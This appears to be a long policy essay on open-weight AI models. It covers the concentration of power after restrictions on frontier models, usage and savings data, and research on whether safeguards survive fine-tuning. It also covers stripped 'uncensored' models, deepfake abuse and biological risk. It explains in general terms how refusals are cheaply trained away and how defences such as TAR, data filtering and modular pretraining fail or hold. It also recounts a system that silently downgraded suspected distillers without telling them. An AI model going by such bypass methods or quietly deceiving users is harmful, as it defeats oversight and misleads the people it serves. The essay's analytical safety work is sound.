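Efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals can also concentrate power. The Stimson Center argues that the controls that followed Claude Mythos are handing power over AI to a few companies and US agencies. Anthropic first gave the model only to chosen companies. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, federal agencies can examine some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, an order shut off Fable and Mythos. The Stimson Center worries that officials can use the same tools both to protect the public and to punish a company that displeases them.

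It also describes a smaller episode from Fable's launch. When Fable's safeguards flagged a user for suspected distillation of the model, they passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 without telling the user. Researchers accused Anthropic of hindering open AI research, and the company apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. A company that can secretly give would-be competitors a worse product has considerable power over them, whatever its motives.

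The Stimson Center wants governments to focus on resilience instead, above all on fixing software flaws faster. It criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the agency that defends American infrastructure against hackers. It concedes that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right, but expects an open model with the same abilities within about a year, which would make the restriction pointless.

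That forecast also weakens the warning about power. If everyone can download an equivalent of Mythos within a year, the chosen companies' advantage from that model lasts at most a year. But if officials restrict each new frontier model in turn, the chosen companies will always be some months ahead of everyone else. How much that matters depends on what a group can do with a lead of a few months.

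### Can a public model check a stronger private one?

Some of the strongest models are available only to their developers. Uren notes that one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was more capable than anything the company had released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company using such systems internally could acquire abilities normally held by states, including intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks. Traditional coups need many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse, but a small group might seize power without them if AI systems did their work.

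Supporters of open weights can answer that courts, journalists, opposition parties and other companies would then need capable AI of their own to find intrusions, secure their networks and examine evidence of a plot. If the group that wanted power also controlled everyone's access to AI, it could cut off its opponents when they most needed help.

The reply is that a model some months behind may be no match for the private one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why a small lead could become decisive. If growth keeps accelerating, the leader's proportional advantage increases even when everyone else follows the same path at the same distance in time. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, such as the amount of research a group's AI systems can do, the advantage is

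leader's advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open models lag the leader by six months and the doubling time is a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. If AI speeds up research until the doubling time is one month, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64. The leader could also use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce minerals, chip materials or power station sites before others recognised their value, and access to an open model would not let others recover those assets.

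Open models' true lag is probably longer than the published figure. Raschka's estimate of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro compares it with models already released. If a laboratory used its best model internally for three months before launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months behind that laboratory. The methods that open developers publish also help the leaders, who can read them without publishing their own. In their interview, Ball and Lambert expected the American laboratories' lead to grow as their advantages in computing power, data and talent compounded. Public indexes could miss this growth because they cannot measure unreleased models.

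The size of the lead matters most in direct contests. If an attacker's model can find flaws that the defender's model misses, the defender may lose even with a very good model. Other work only requires a model that is good enough. An auditor can use last year's model to trace missing money, and a power company can use it to keep its systems running after a provider cuts it off. Public models can therefore make it harder for a small group to coerce everyone else by threatening to cut off access, but they can't be relied on to defeat a much stronger system. Letting legislators, courts and independent inspectors see how companies use their unreleased models would address the danger from those stronger systems more directly.

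*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds a condition drawn from research on coups. Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can take over, and dividing computing power might work similarly. But this division helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. If a parliament's three backup open models all ran in the data centres of the same two cloud companies, anyone who controlled both companies could stop all three. The parliament would be safer with one weaker model on its own servers.

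## How much is open access worth in use, and how much of that needs the weights?

Usage figures show what people do with open-weight models in ordinary times, and by late 2026 people were using them heavily. The figures would barely reflect the value of a backup model on a parliament's own servers, which might sit idle for years and then matter enormously for a week. Most users never handle the weights, so heavy use alone doesn't show that they needed the weights to be public.

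### Traffic and surveys

Companies that route requests to many models publish the most detailed figures. On OpenRouter, as noted above, open-weight models processed 78% of tokens in late November 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open models' share on a similar gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company, rose from under 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, but that they took only 14% of spending. The data company Databricks found that open models' share among enterprises rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Menlo Ventures' survey of American businesses puts the share at 19%.

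Much of this spread comes from whose requests each company counts. The economist Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who want to swap between models, and they are the most likely to try an open one. Vercel's count has the opposite bias. According to *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), it includes only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so it leaves out Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

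Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work, because agents reread a lot of text. In October 2026, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. One developer who moves a busy coding agent to DeepSeek can therefore change the token share more than an office that moves all its chats there.

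Open models' share of customers is much smaller than their share of tokens. In June, when open models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Business use has fallen as well as risen. Menlo's 2025 survey found that the open share had dropped from 19% to 13%, as heise online's *Changing of the guard* reported.

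Among software developers, use is much broader. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who add AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But only 51% of the developers using open models had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. That works out to about 40% of all the developers surveyed running open models in production and 45% running closed ones.

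Developers who used open models complained about deploying, scaling and maintaining them, work that a closed provider does for its customers. Few complained about the models' quality. Open-model users at large enterprises were only slightly more likely to have reached production than those at small businesses (57% compared with 53%), although large companies may be better able to hire people for this work.

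### How many people run models on their own devices?

Lambert and Brand counted about two billion downloads of the leading open language models between November 2023 and March 2026. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop, accounted for roughly 75% of those downloads.

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because they include every request for a model's file. A program that fetches a model each time it runs a test can add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads Kimi K3 once and serves a million people from its own copy adds one. Longpre and colleagues corrected for some of this by counting each user at most once a day, but still found that automatic downloads dominated the figures for older models. The testing software for vLLM, for example, keeps fetching a tiny Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

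Their data also contain the best available clue about how much people use models on personal devices. LM Studio is a program for running models on a personal computer, and its community publishes compressed copies of other developers' models. Those copies made up 16.4% of Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Another 2.6% came from a group that converts models for Apple computers.

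Roughly a fifth of the downloads of recent models were of files prepared for people's own machines. We can't convert this into a number of people. An enthusiast who tries ten models counts ten times, and users of Ollama, another popular program, usually download from Ollama's own library, which these figures don't cover. Outsiders also can't tell how often people use a model once it is on their laptop.

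### What the savings are worth

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models more often. Nagle works at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The two economists used OpenRouter's records for 14 weeks of summer 2025. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Where they found one, they calculated

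saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price)

Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 received far more use. Moving all such requests to open models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by between 57% and 80%, depending on how the replacement was chosen. Applying a middle figure of 70.6% to the whole market for model APIs, estimated at $35.1 billion, gives a saving of about $24.8 billion.

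The last step is the least certain. OpenRouter handled about 1% of that market, and the $35.1 billion was itself extrapolated from spending in the first half of the year. The method also assumes that buyers should care only about price and benchmark scores. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, company technology chiefs said they preferred closed models because those models improved faster, their own companies lacked AI staff, and they worried about data security. Nagle and Yue accept that such factors may explain the choice. Much of the $24.8 billion would also have been a transfer from closed developers to their customers, so the gain to society would have been smaller than that figure.

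Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating how much more users of open models would have paid if those models had disappeared and each user had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The increase was between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, or 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending. By this measure, the actual savings from open models in 2025 were small.

The savings from open models are larger now. American businesses got 19% of their tokens from open models, and at the average prices in Menlo's 2026 report, buying those tokens from closed models would have raised their total bill by about 18%. That overstates the loss, because someone who gives up a cheap open model will usually switch to a cheap closed one. On Vercel's gateway, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost less than three times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Flash. At that ratio, the total bill would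 rise by about 7%, provided the cheap closed model could do the work.

Other evidence suggests that the switch to open models has become important to prices. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter's analysts attributed 28% of the 2026 fall in its average token price to customers moving to cheaper open models and 33% to the reuse of input that the servers had already processed.

These calculations all assume that closed developers would charge the same if open models did not exist, which is doubtful. Nagle and Yue found that some open models had as many as 19 competing hosts, and that models with more hosts tended to cost less. All five sellers of Claude Sonnet 4 in the same period charged the same price. The estimates also leave out local use, fine-tuned models and whatever other developers learn from a release, so the true value is probably higher than the reverse calculation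 implies.

However, some of the benefit that people credit to open weights comes from the models being cheap or good. Within two weeks of its launch, Kimi K3 was processing nearly two thirds of all Kimi tokens on Vercel's gateway. For most of that time, Moonshot had not released the weights, so many early customers must have chosen K3 for its quality or price.

### What researchers need the weights for

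Much research on language models consists of sending prompts and studying the answers, which researchers can do through a paid interface. Counting papers that use open models would therefore overstate how many need the weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, do need access to those numbers.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws made it give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of these questions. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and did not have GPT-4o's weights. They also found the effect in an open Qwen model.

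Finding the cause required looking inside a model. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues did this with a Qwen model that has 14 billion weights. They compared its internal numbers when it gave harmful and harmless answers, found a consistent difference, and removed it, which largely stopped the harmful answers. OpenAI's researchers did related work inside GPT-4o, but nobody outside the company could repeat it on that model.

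A company can also withdraw a closed model before anyone has checked the results obtained with it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that around a hundred papers had used. After protests from researchers, it kept Codex available to those it approved. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model can repeat an experiment years later. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of open release, though they acknowledge that nobody can repeat the training itself without the data and code.

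The weights of a very large model are of limited use to most universities. Even when the strongest open models were far smaller, CSET warned that many researchers lacked the computing power to experiment with them thoroughly. Running K3 takes a data-centre server, and experiments on its internals would need even more memory. By contrast, Soligo and Turner's model fits on one good graphics card.

### Small languages, patient records and places without internet

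INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, built its BgGPT models by further training Google's open Gemma 2 models on more than 100 billion tokens of Bulgarian and English text. The larger model has 27 billion weights. In their 2024 paper, Anton Alexandrov and colleagues report strong results in Bulgarian with no loss of ability in English.

A fine-tuning service would have been a poor substitute for the weights. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o that year, so training on 100 billion tokens would have cost $2.5 million, if the company had accepted a job that size. INSAIT also would not have owned the result. But closed models keep getting better at languages like Bulgarian without outside help, so the weights matter more to speakers of languages that developers have little commercial reason to support.

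Medical records are the usual example of data that cannot go to an outside company. In a 2024 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Isabella Wiest and colleagues ran Llama 2 on local hardware to find signs of liver disease in 500 patient histories from an American research database. The version with 70 billion weights found every patient with cirrhosis and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, while smaller versions did worse.

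The database's terms forbid researchers to send records to an ordinary chatbot, but PhysioNet, which distributes the database, lets them use closed models through named cloud services if they turn off human review of the data. Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs on servers in the customer's building, offline if the customer prefers. Hospitals with a good legal department may therefore have a lawful alternative to open weights, though a small clinic probably can't negotiate one.

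The documented cases of use without internet are less representative. Meta and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton announced in April 2025 that they had put a version of Llama 3.2 on the International Space Station, so that astronauts could consult technical documents without contacting the ground. Both companies had an interest in the publicity, and a space station is not much like a village school. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) mentions rescue drones and electric vehicles, which must respond without waiting for a distant server and keep working when the connection drops. They need a model on board, but a manufacturer can install one without publishing its weights, as phone makers already do. Someone who wants to build an offline tool that no large company has thought worth selling does need public weights.

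### Compared with the next-best access

A sceptic might ask what people would lose if they had every kind of access to a particular new model except its weights. One alternative to releasing the weights is structured access, in which a developer gives chosen users deeper access to a closed model under conditions. In their 2023 paper, Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues proposed pursuing the benefits of openness in such ways when a model was too dangerous to publish. The same year, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager worked out the idea for researchers. They wanted developers to offer an interface through which outside researchers could fine-tune a model and examine its internals without being able to copy it.

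The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project based at Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared machines so that researchers can study them without downloading the weights or owning the hardware. A researcher sends in a short program that reads or changes the numbers inside the model, and gets the results back. A closed developer could build something similar, though it would have to stop people from using the interface to copy the model or find ways around its safeguards.

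The harder problem is that the developer decides who gets access. Anthropic refused Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, so even a government tester can be left out. A researcher whose findings might embarrass the developer has more reason to worry about being refused, and an unknown graduate student may not get an answer. Open weights let people start work without first convincing anyone that their idea is worthwhile.

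| Benefit | Paid closed interface | Fine-tuning by the developer | Structured access | Older or smaller open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap routine work | Mostly, while cheap closed models exist | Rarely worth the extra cost | No | Yes |
| Adapting to a small language | Only as far as the developer has trained for it | Partly, with modest amounts of text | Only if the programme allows it | Yes |
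| Work on regulated data | Often, under a suitable contract | Sometimes, if the training data may leave the building | Rarely | Yes, if the model is good enough |
| Use without internet | Only with an on-site version | No | No | Yes |
| Studying a model's internals | No | No | Yes, if the interface exposes them | Yes, except for abilities that only newer models have |
| Repeating old experiments | Until the developer withdraws the model | Until the developer withdraws the model | While the programme keeps the old version | Yes |
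| Protection from refusals and withdrawal | No | No | No | Yes |
| The newest abilities under the user's own control | No | No | No | Only after a delay |

### The newest model and all the others

The claim that open access has only modest value is weak when applied to open models as a whole. Without them, people would lose most offline use, independent interpretability research and the ability to adapt a model without permission. Estimates of users' savings based on hosted traffic include none of these losses.

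The claim is much stronger against releasing one more very large model. Without it, people would still have every closed model they could pay for and every open model already released, so the new release is worth only what it adds to those. Most of the documented benefits came from models well below the frontier, and the work behind them would have continued if Moonshot had not released K3's weights. BgGPT has at most 27 billion weights, Soligo and Turner studied a model with 14 billion, and most downloads are of even smaller models.

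Businesses, however, do not see last year's model as an adequate substitute. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of the tokens in July 2026 went through models that were not available there six months earlier. Open models' share of spending more than doubled that month, to 8.6%, and Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 accounted for over 90% of the growth. Customers paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token for those two models, presumably because cheaper open models could not do the same work.

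Most of these customers could have bought a closed model instead, or used K3 through Moonshot alone. The people with no good alternative needed both the abilities of a recent model and control of the machine it ran on. Hugging Face's investigators were in that position in July 2026, when GLM-5.2 was about a month old. There may be few such users in an ordinary month, but holding back a large model would hurt them far more than it would hurt the average customer.

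Withholding large models would also affect the small ones that developers distil from them. A company could keep its large model closed and still publish small versions, as Google does with Gemma, but outsiders would get only the sizes and languages it chose.

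## Do safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals for far less than the original training cost. Researchers have looked for longer-lasting safeguards, but most of those added at the end of training have failed under serious testing. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, but the most detailed public experiments used models about four hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.

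### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Refusal training comes later and is short. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals and adjusts the weights until the model answers that way. This leaves its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Someone who wants a compliant model therefore only has to change how it responds, which takes very little data.

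*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. A grading program scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help). An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tampering still pushed all 21 models above 0.74, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. A few tests on larger models gave similar results, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93.

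When the researchers dropped the condition about general knowledge, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have agreed to almost any request but given little useful help. The harmfulness score is also limited because answers that sound helpful score higher whether or not their instructions would work.

Tampering is also cheap. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. (Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.) Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

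People also weaken a model's refusals by accident. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own letters and end up with one that answers requests the original would have declined. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness scores with little loss of ability. The effect varies a lot between models. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on a popular set of harmless instructions caused no obvious drop in safety for Llama 3 but a severe one for Qwen2.5. Removing the riskiest fifth of the examples helped, though some models still ended up much less safe than they started.

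A business that fine-tunes a model should test the model's refusals again, because the developer's test results no longer apply. The business can also put its own filter around the model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build safeguards that an attacker could not train away. Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack. It starts with a model that already has some safeguard. In each round, the software fine-tunes the model as an attacker would and measures how far the dangerous ability has come back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. Roughly, the training looks for weights that minimise

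a × (dangerous ability after an attack) + b × (useful ability lost)

where a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness.

Training the model to maximise the attacker's error made it resist only the first few steps of an attack. The resistance lasted through the whole simulated attack when the training instead maximised the model's uncertainty about dangerous text. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models against up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps.

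Later tests were less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR model had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended version. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few users would choose such a model over a rival that scores more than twice as high, so a developer has little reason to publish it.

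The same researchers applied seven defences of this kind to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences left the Llama models scoring below 0.10 on the general test, yet tampering still brought average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help against accidents or a customer who slips a few bad examples into a company's fine-tuning service, but they won't stop someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

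Unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, have a similar record. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands of hostile examples or more, but outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred training steps.

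### Leaving the knowledge out

If a developer removes the relevant text before pretraining, an attacker has to teach the model the subject almost from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats.

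Their filter looked for documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version removed every such document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser version, used for the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. This classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the removed material. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the safeguards added after training.

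The models knew little biology to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they could answer half the questions on a public test of biothreat-related knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on that test, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed the questions that models could answer by such tricks, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about a model that starts with a professional's knowledge.

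A hobbyist could also afford an attack of this size. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $140 at the daily chip price implied by Lambert's figures. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, and they expect the data to be the harder part. The public test and its 24,453 accompanying documents come from a project that cost over $200,000. Someone collecting truly dangerous material would need the expertise to recognise it, and a person with that expertise has less need of the model. This is a good argument for filtering as a defence against amateurs, but a weaker one when a group already includes a biologist and wants the model to tutor its other members.

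### How much harder does filtering make it?

Two later projects used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One of them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For removing whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The model filtered by words and phrases scored around chance on two medical exams. Its biology scores fell slightly, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

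They also tested a common objection to filtering, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to know when to refuse. After refusal training, the model without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't start refusing ordinary questions. To refuse, it apparently only had to recognize that a subject was unfamiliar.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train on before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

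| Protection | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 tokens | 120,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing words and phrases | 160,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, with negative lessons | 390,000 | 470,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

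At the largest model size, negative lessons made the attacker's job take twenty times as long, with almost no loss in general ability and a moderate loss in biology. The trend with size is encouraging. But the attacker still needs only about two million tokens, which is as much text as fifteen or twenty books and about 0.01% of what the developer used for pretraining.

The figure for removing documents looks much worse, at 100,000 tokens, than O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, but the first measures how well a model predicts text and the second how well it answers questions. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer medical questions, so text prediction probably recovers first. The question-answering result is likely to be the better guide for someone who wants reliable instructions. Neither project tested whether an attacker could restore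 a skill that takes many correct steps in a row.

Filtering training data reduces a model's usefulness most where harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Few users would miss papers on making a virus more transmissible, but a model trained without text on software vulnerabilities would be a poor coding assistant. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic, perhaps because abuse requires no specialist knowledge.

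### Handing the model the missing pages

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. They lacked particular facts but could still understand a scientific passage, a general ability that a developer can't remove without ruining the model. An attacker can therefore supply the missing facts by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers, without any fine-tuning.

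Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But fine-tuning removes this safeguard because it is added after training. Combining fine-tuning with supplied abstracts overcame every defence the researchers had.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right papers can also read them without a model, so the model may add little. This seems right for a single fact but less so for a long project, where most of the work is choosing the right papers and noticing which one is wrong. Human experts search their own field much better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues expect the same to hold for models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, filtering would still protect against an attacker who supplies documents.

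### A module that stays behind

A developer who filters training data must either give everyone the same model, which lacks the filtered knowledge, or pay to train several. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get several versions from one training run. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio and two work at Anthropic, which also supplied computing power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this work because it sells different levels of access to closed models.

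Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the software trains on a virology paper, it switches on the virology module and always updates it, but it updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore collects in the module. During training on ordinary text, the software occasionally switches on a random module so that the main model learns to work with or without it. The output of each layer is

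output = core + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A developer could keep the full model on its own servers for approved virologists and publish a copy with the virology module deleted.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They scored each version by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training as building five separate models. General performance barely fell.

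GRAM removed knowledge of the chosen subjects more effectively than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. The stripped GRAM model predicted text on those subjects only as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched an ordinary model at 85%. Real training data contains many mislabelled documents, so this may be the method's most useful property.

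Roland and colleagues tested a small attack, fine-tuning the stripped models on about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the missing ability, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A stripped model could presumably still use a virology paper pasted into the prompt, as the filtered models could.

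*Pristine Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators, with a detachable branch for unsafe content. Reattaching the branch restores much of the model's ability to generate that content, so the developer would have to guard the branch as carefully as a closed model's weights.

Most people would lose little if an open model came without its virology module. A missing cybersecurity module would be harder to accept. Without that knowledge, GLM-5.2 might have been no more useful to Hugging Face's investigators than the closed models that refused. Modules would also let the developer control access to the subjects they cover again, because the developer would decide who gets the complete model.

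### What testers cannot yet measure

When a tampering test fails to break a model, a better attack may still succeed, so the results show the minimum an attacker can do, not the maximum. Researchers also measure attacks in different units, such as training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, which makes it hard to tell whether one defence is stronger than another.

Casper and colleagues list other open questions that matter for release decisions: how much the difficulty of collecting dangerous data would slow an attacker, whether a very large model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that passed the filter, and whether models that learn more from each example need stricter filters. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss suggested that its filtering had not been effective, but developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders can't tell why some work and others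 don't.

Few developers report any tampering tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss had published results from hostile fine-tuning done before release, and none of the documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without describing it, but a hospital choosing a model or an official assessing its risks can't rely on unpublished tests.

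Tracking a model after release is just as hard. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to work out whether one descends from the other, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Quantisation or fine-tuning can also make a hidden mark in a model's output undetectable. So nobody can say how many copies of a particular model stripped of its safeguards are in use.

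### Stripped models and open servers

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of modifying it themselves. Tse and colleagues explain that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else.

Casper and colleagues estimate that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards. Bahrad Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories of such models for his 2025 article *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and more than half used a file format designed for consumer hardware. The 20 modified models he tested complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. A small share of the uploaders accounted for most of the downloads, so a hosting site that wanted to make these models harder to find could start with those uploaders.

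These numbers measure the supply of models, not how much harm people do with them. Many users want to write violent fiction, test their own networks or avoid the wrongful refusals that toxicologists and security engineers run into. But some versions are openly made for crime, and Casper and colleagues cite research that identified models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

Self-hosted models also cause problems when their owners are careless. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a survey of computers running Ollama that accepted requests from anyone on the internet. Over 293 days, they found about 175,000 such computers in 130 countries, although many appeared only briefly. Nearly half offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other services. At least 201 ran with standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety limits.

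A stranger can use an exposed machine for free, and any abuse then appears to come from its owner. Many owners probably don't know their machines are exposed, and each has to find out and change the settings.

### Sexual images of real people and children

The clearest harm from open weights so far has come from image generators, mostly small ones. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

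In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. They warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. Once open video models improved, the number of AI-generated abuse videos the charity identified rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

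Adults are targets too. Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported in 2025 that two model-sharing sites hosted almost 35,000 image models, each altered to depict a particular real person. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many uploaders signalled that the models were meant for making sexual images. Making such a model takes only a consumer-grade computer.

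Most of the models were on Civitai, a site that banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users had saved copies, and by July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

Closed models can do the same damage when their owners allow it. Around the start of 2026, users of X used xAI's Grok to digitally undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. But governments could put pressure on xAI, and it restricted the feature within weeks. No company can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released in 2022, that people already have on their own computers.

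Filtering training data for safety might have helped at the start, but among the image and video models commonly used for deepfakes, Casper and colleagues found only two, FLUX and Wan, whose documentation mentioned it. Future developers can filter more, but the old models still work well enough to make deepfakes.

Restricting only the largest models, such as Kimi K3, would not cover the image models used for this abuse, which are far smaller and run on an ordinary gaming computer.

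## How much does an open release add to biological risk?

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure open models' contribution by counting cases, as charities can with abusive images, so estimates have to come from tests, experiments and argument.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a method for estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. The analyst starts by naming a particular threat, such as a novice trying to produce a known virus, then estimates how large that risk already is and how well existing defences work against it. After that, the analyst asks what the new model adds, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

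A model adds almost no risk by repeating a textbook passage, however alarming the passage looks. It may add much more if it can tell a beginner why an experiment failed, because the beginner would otherwise need an expert.

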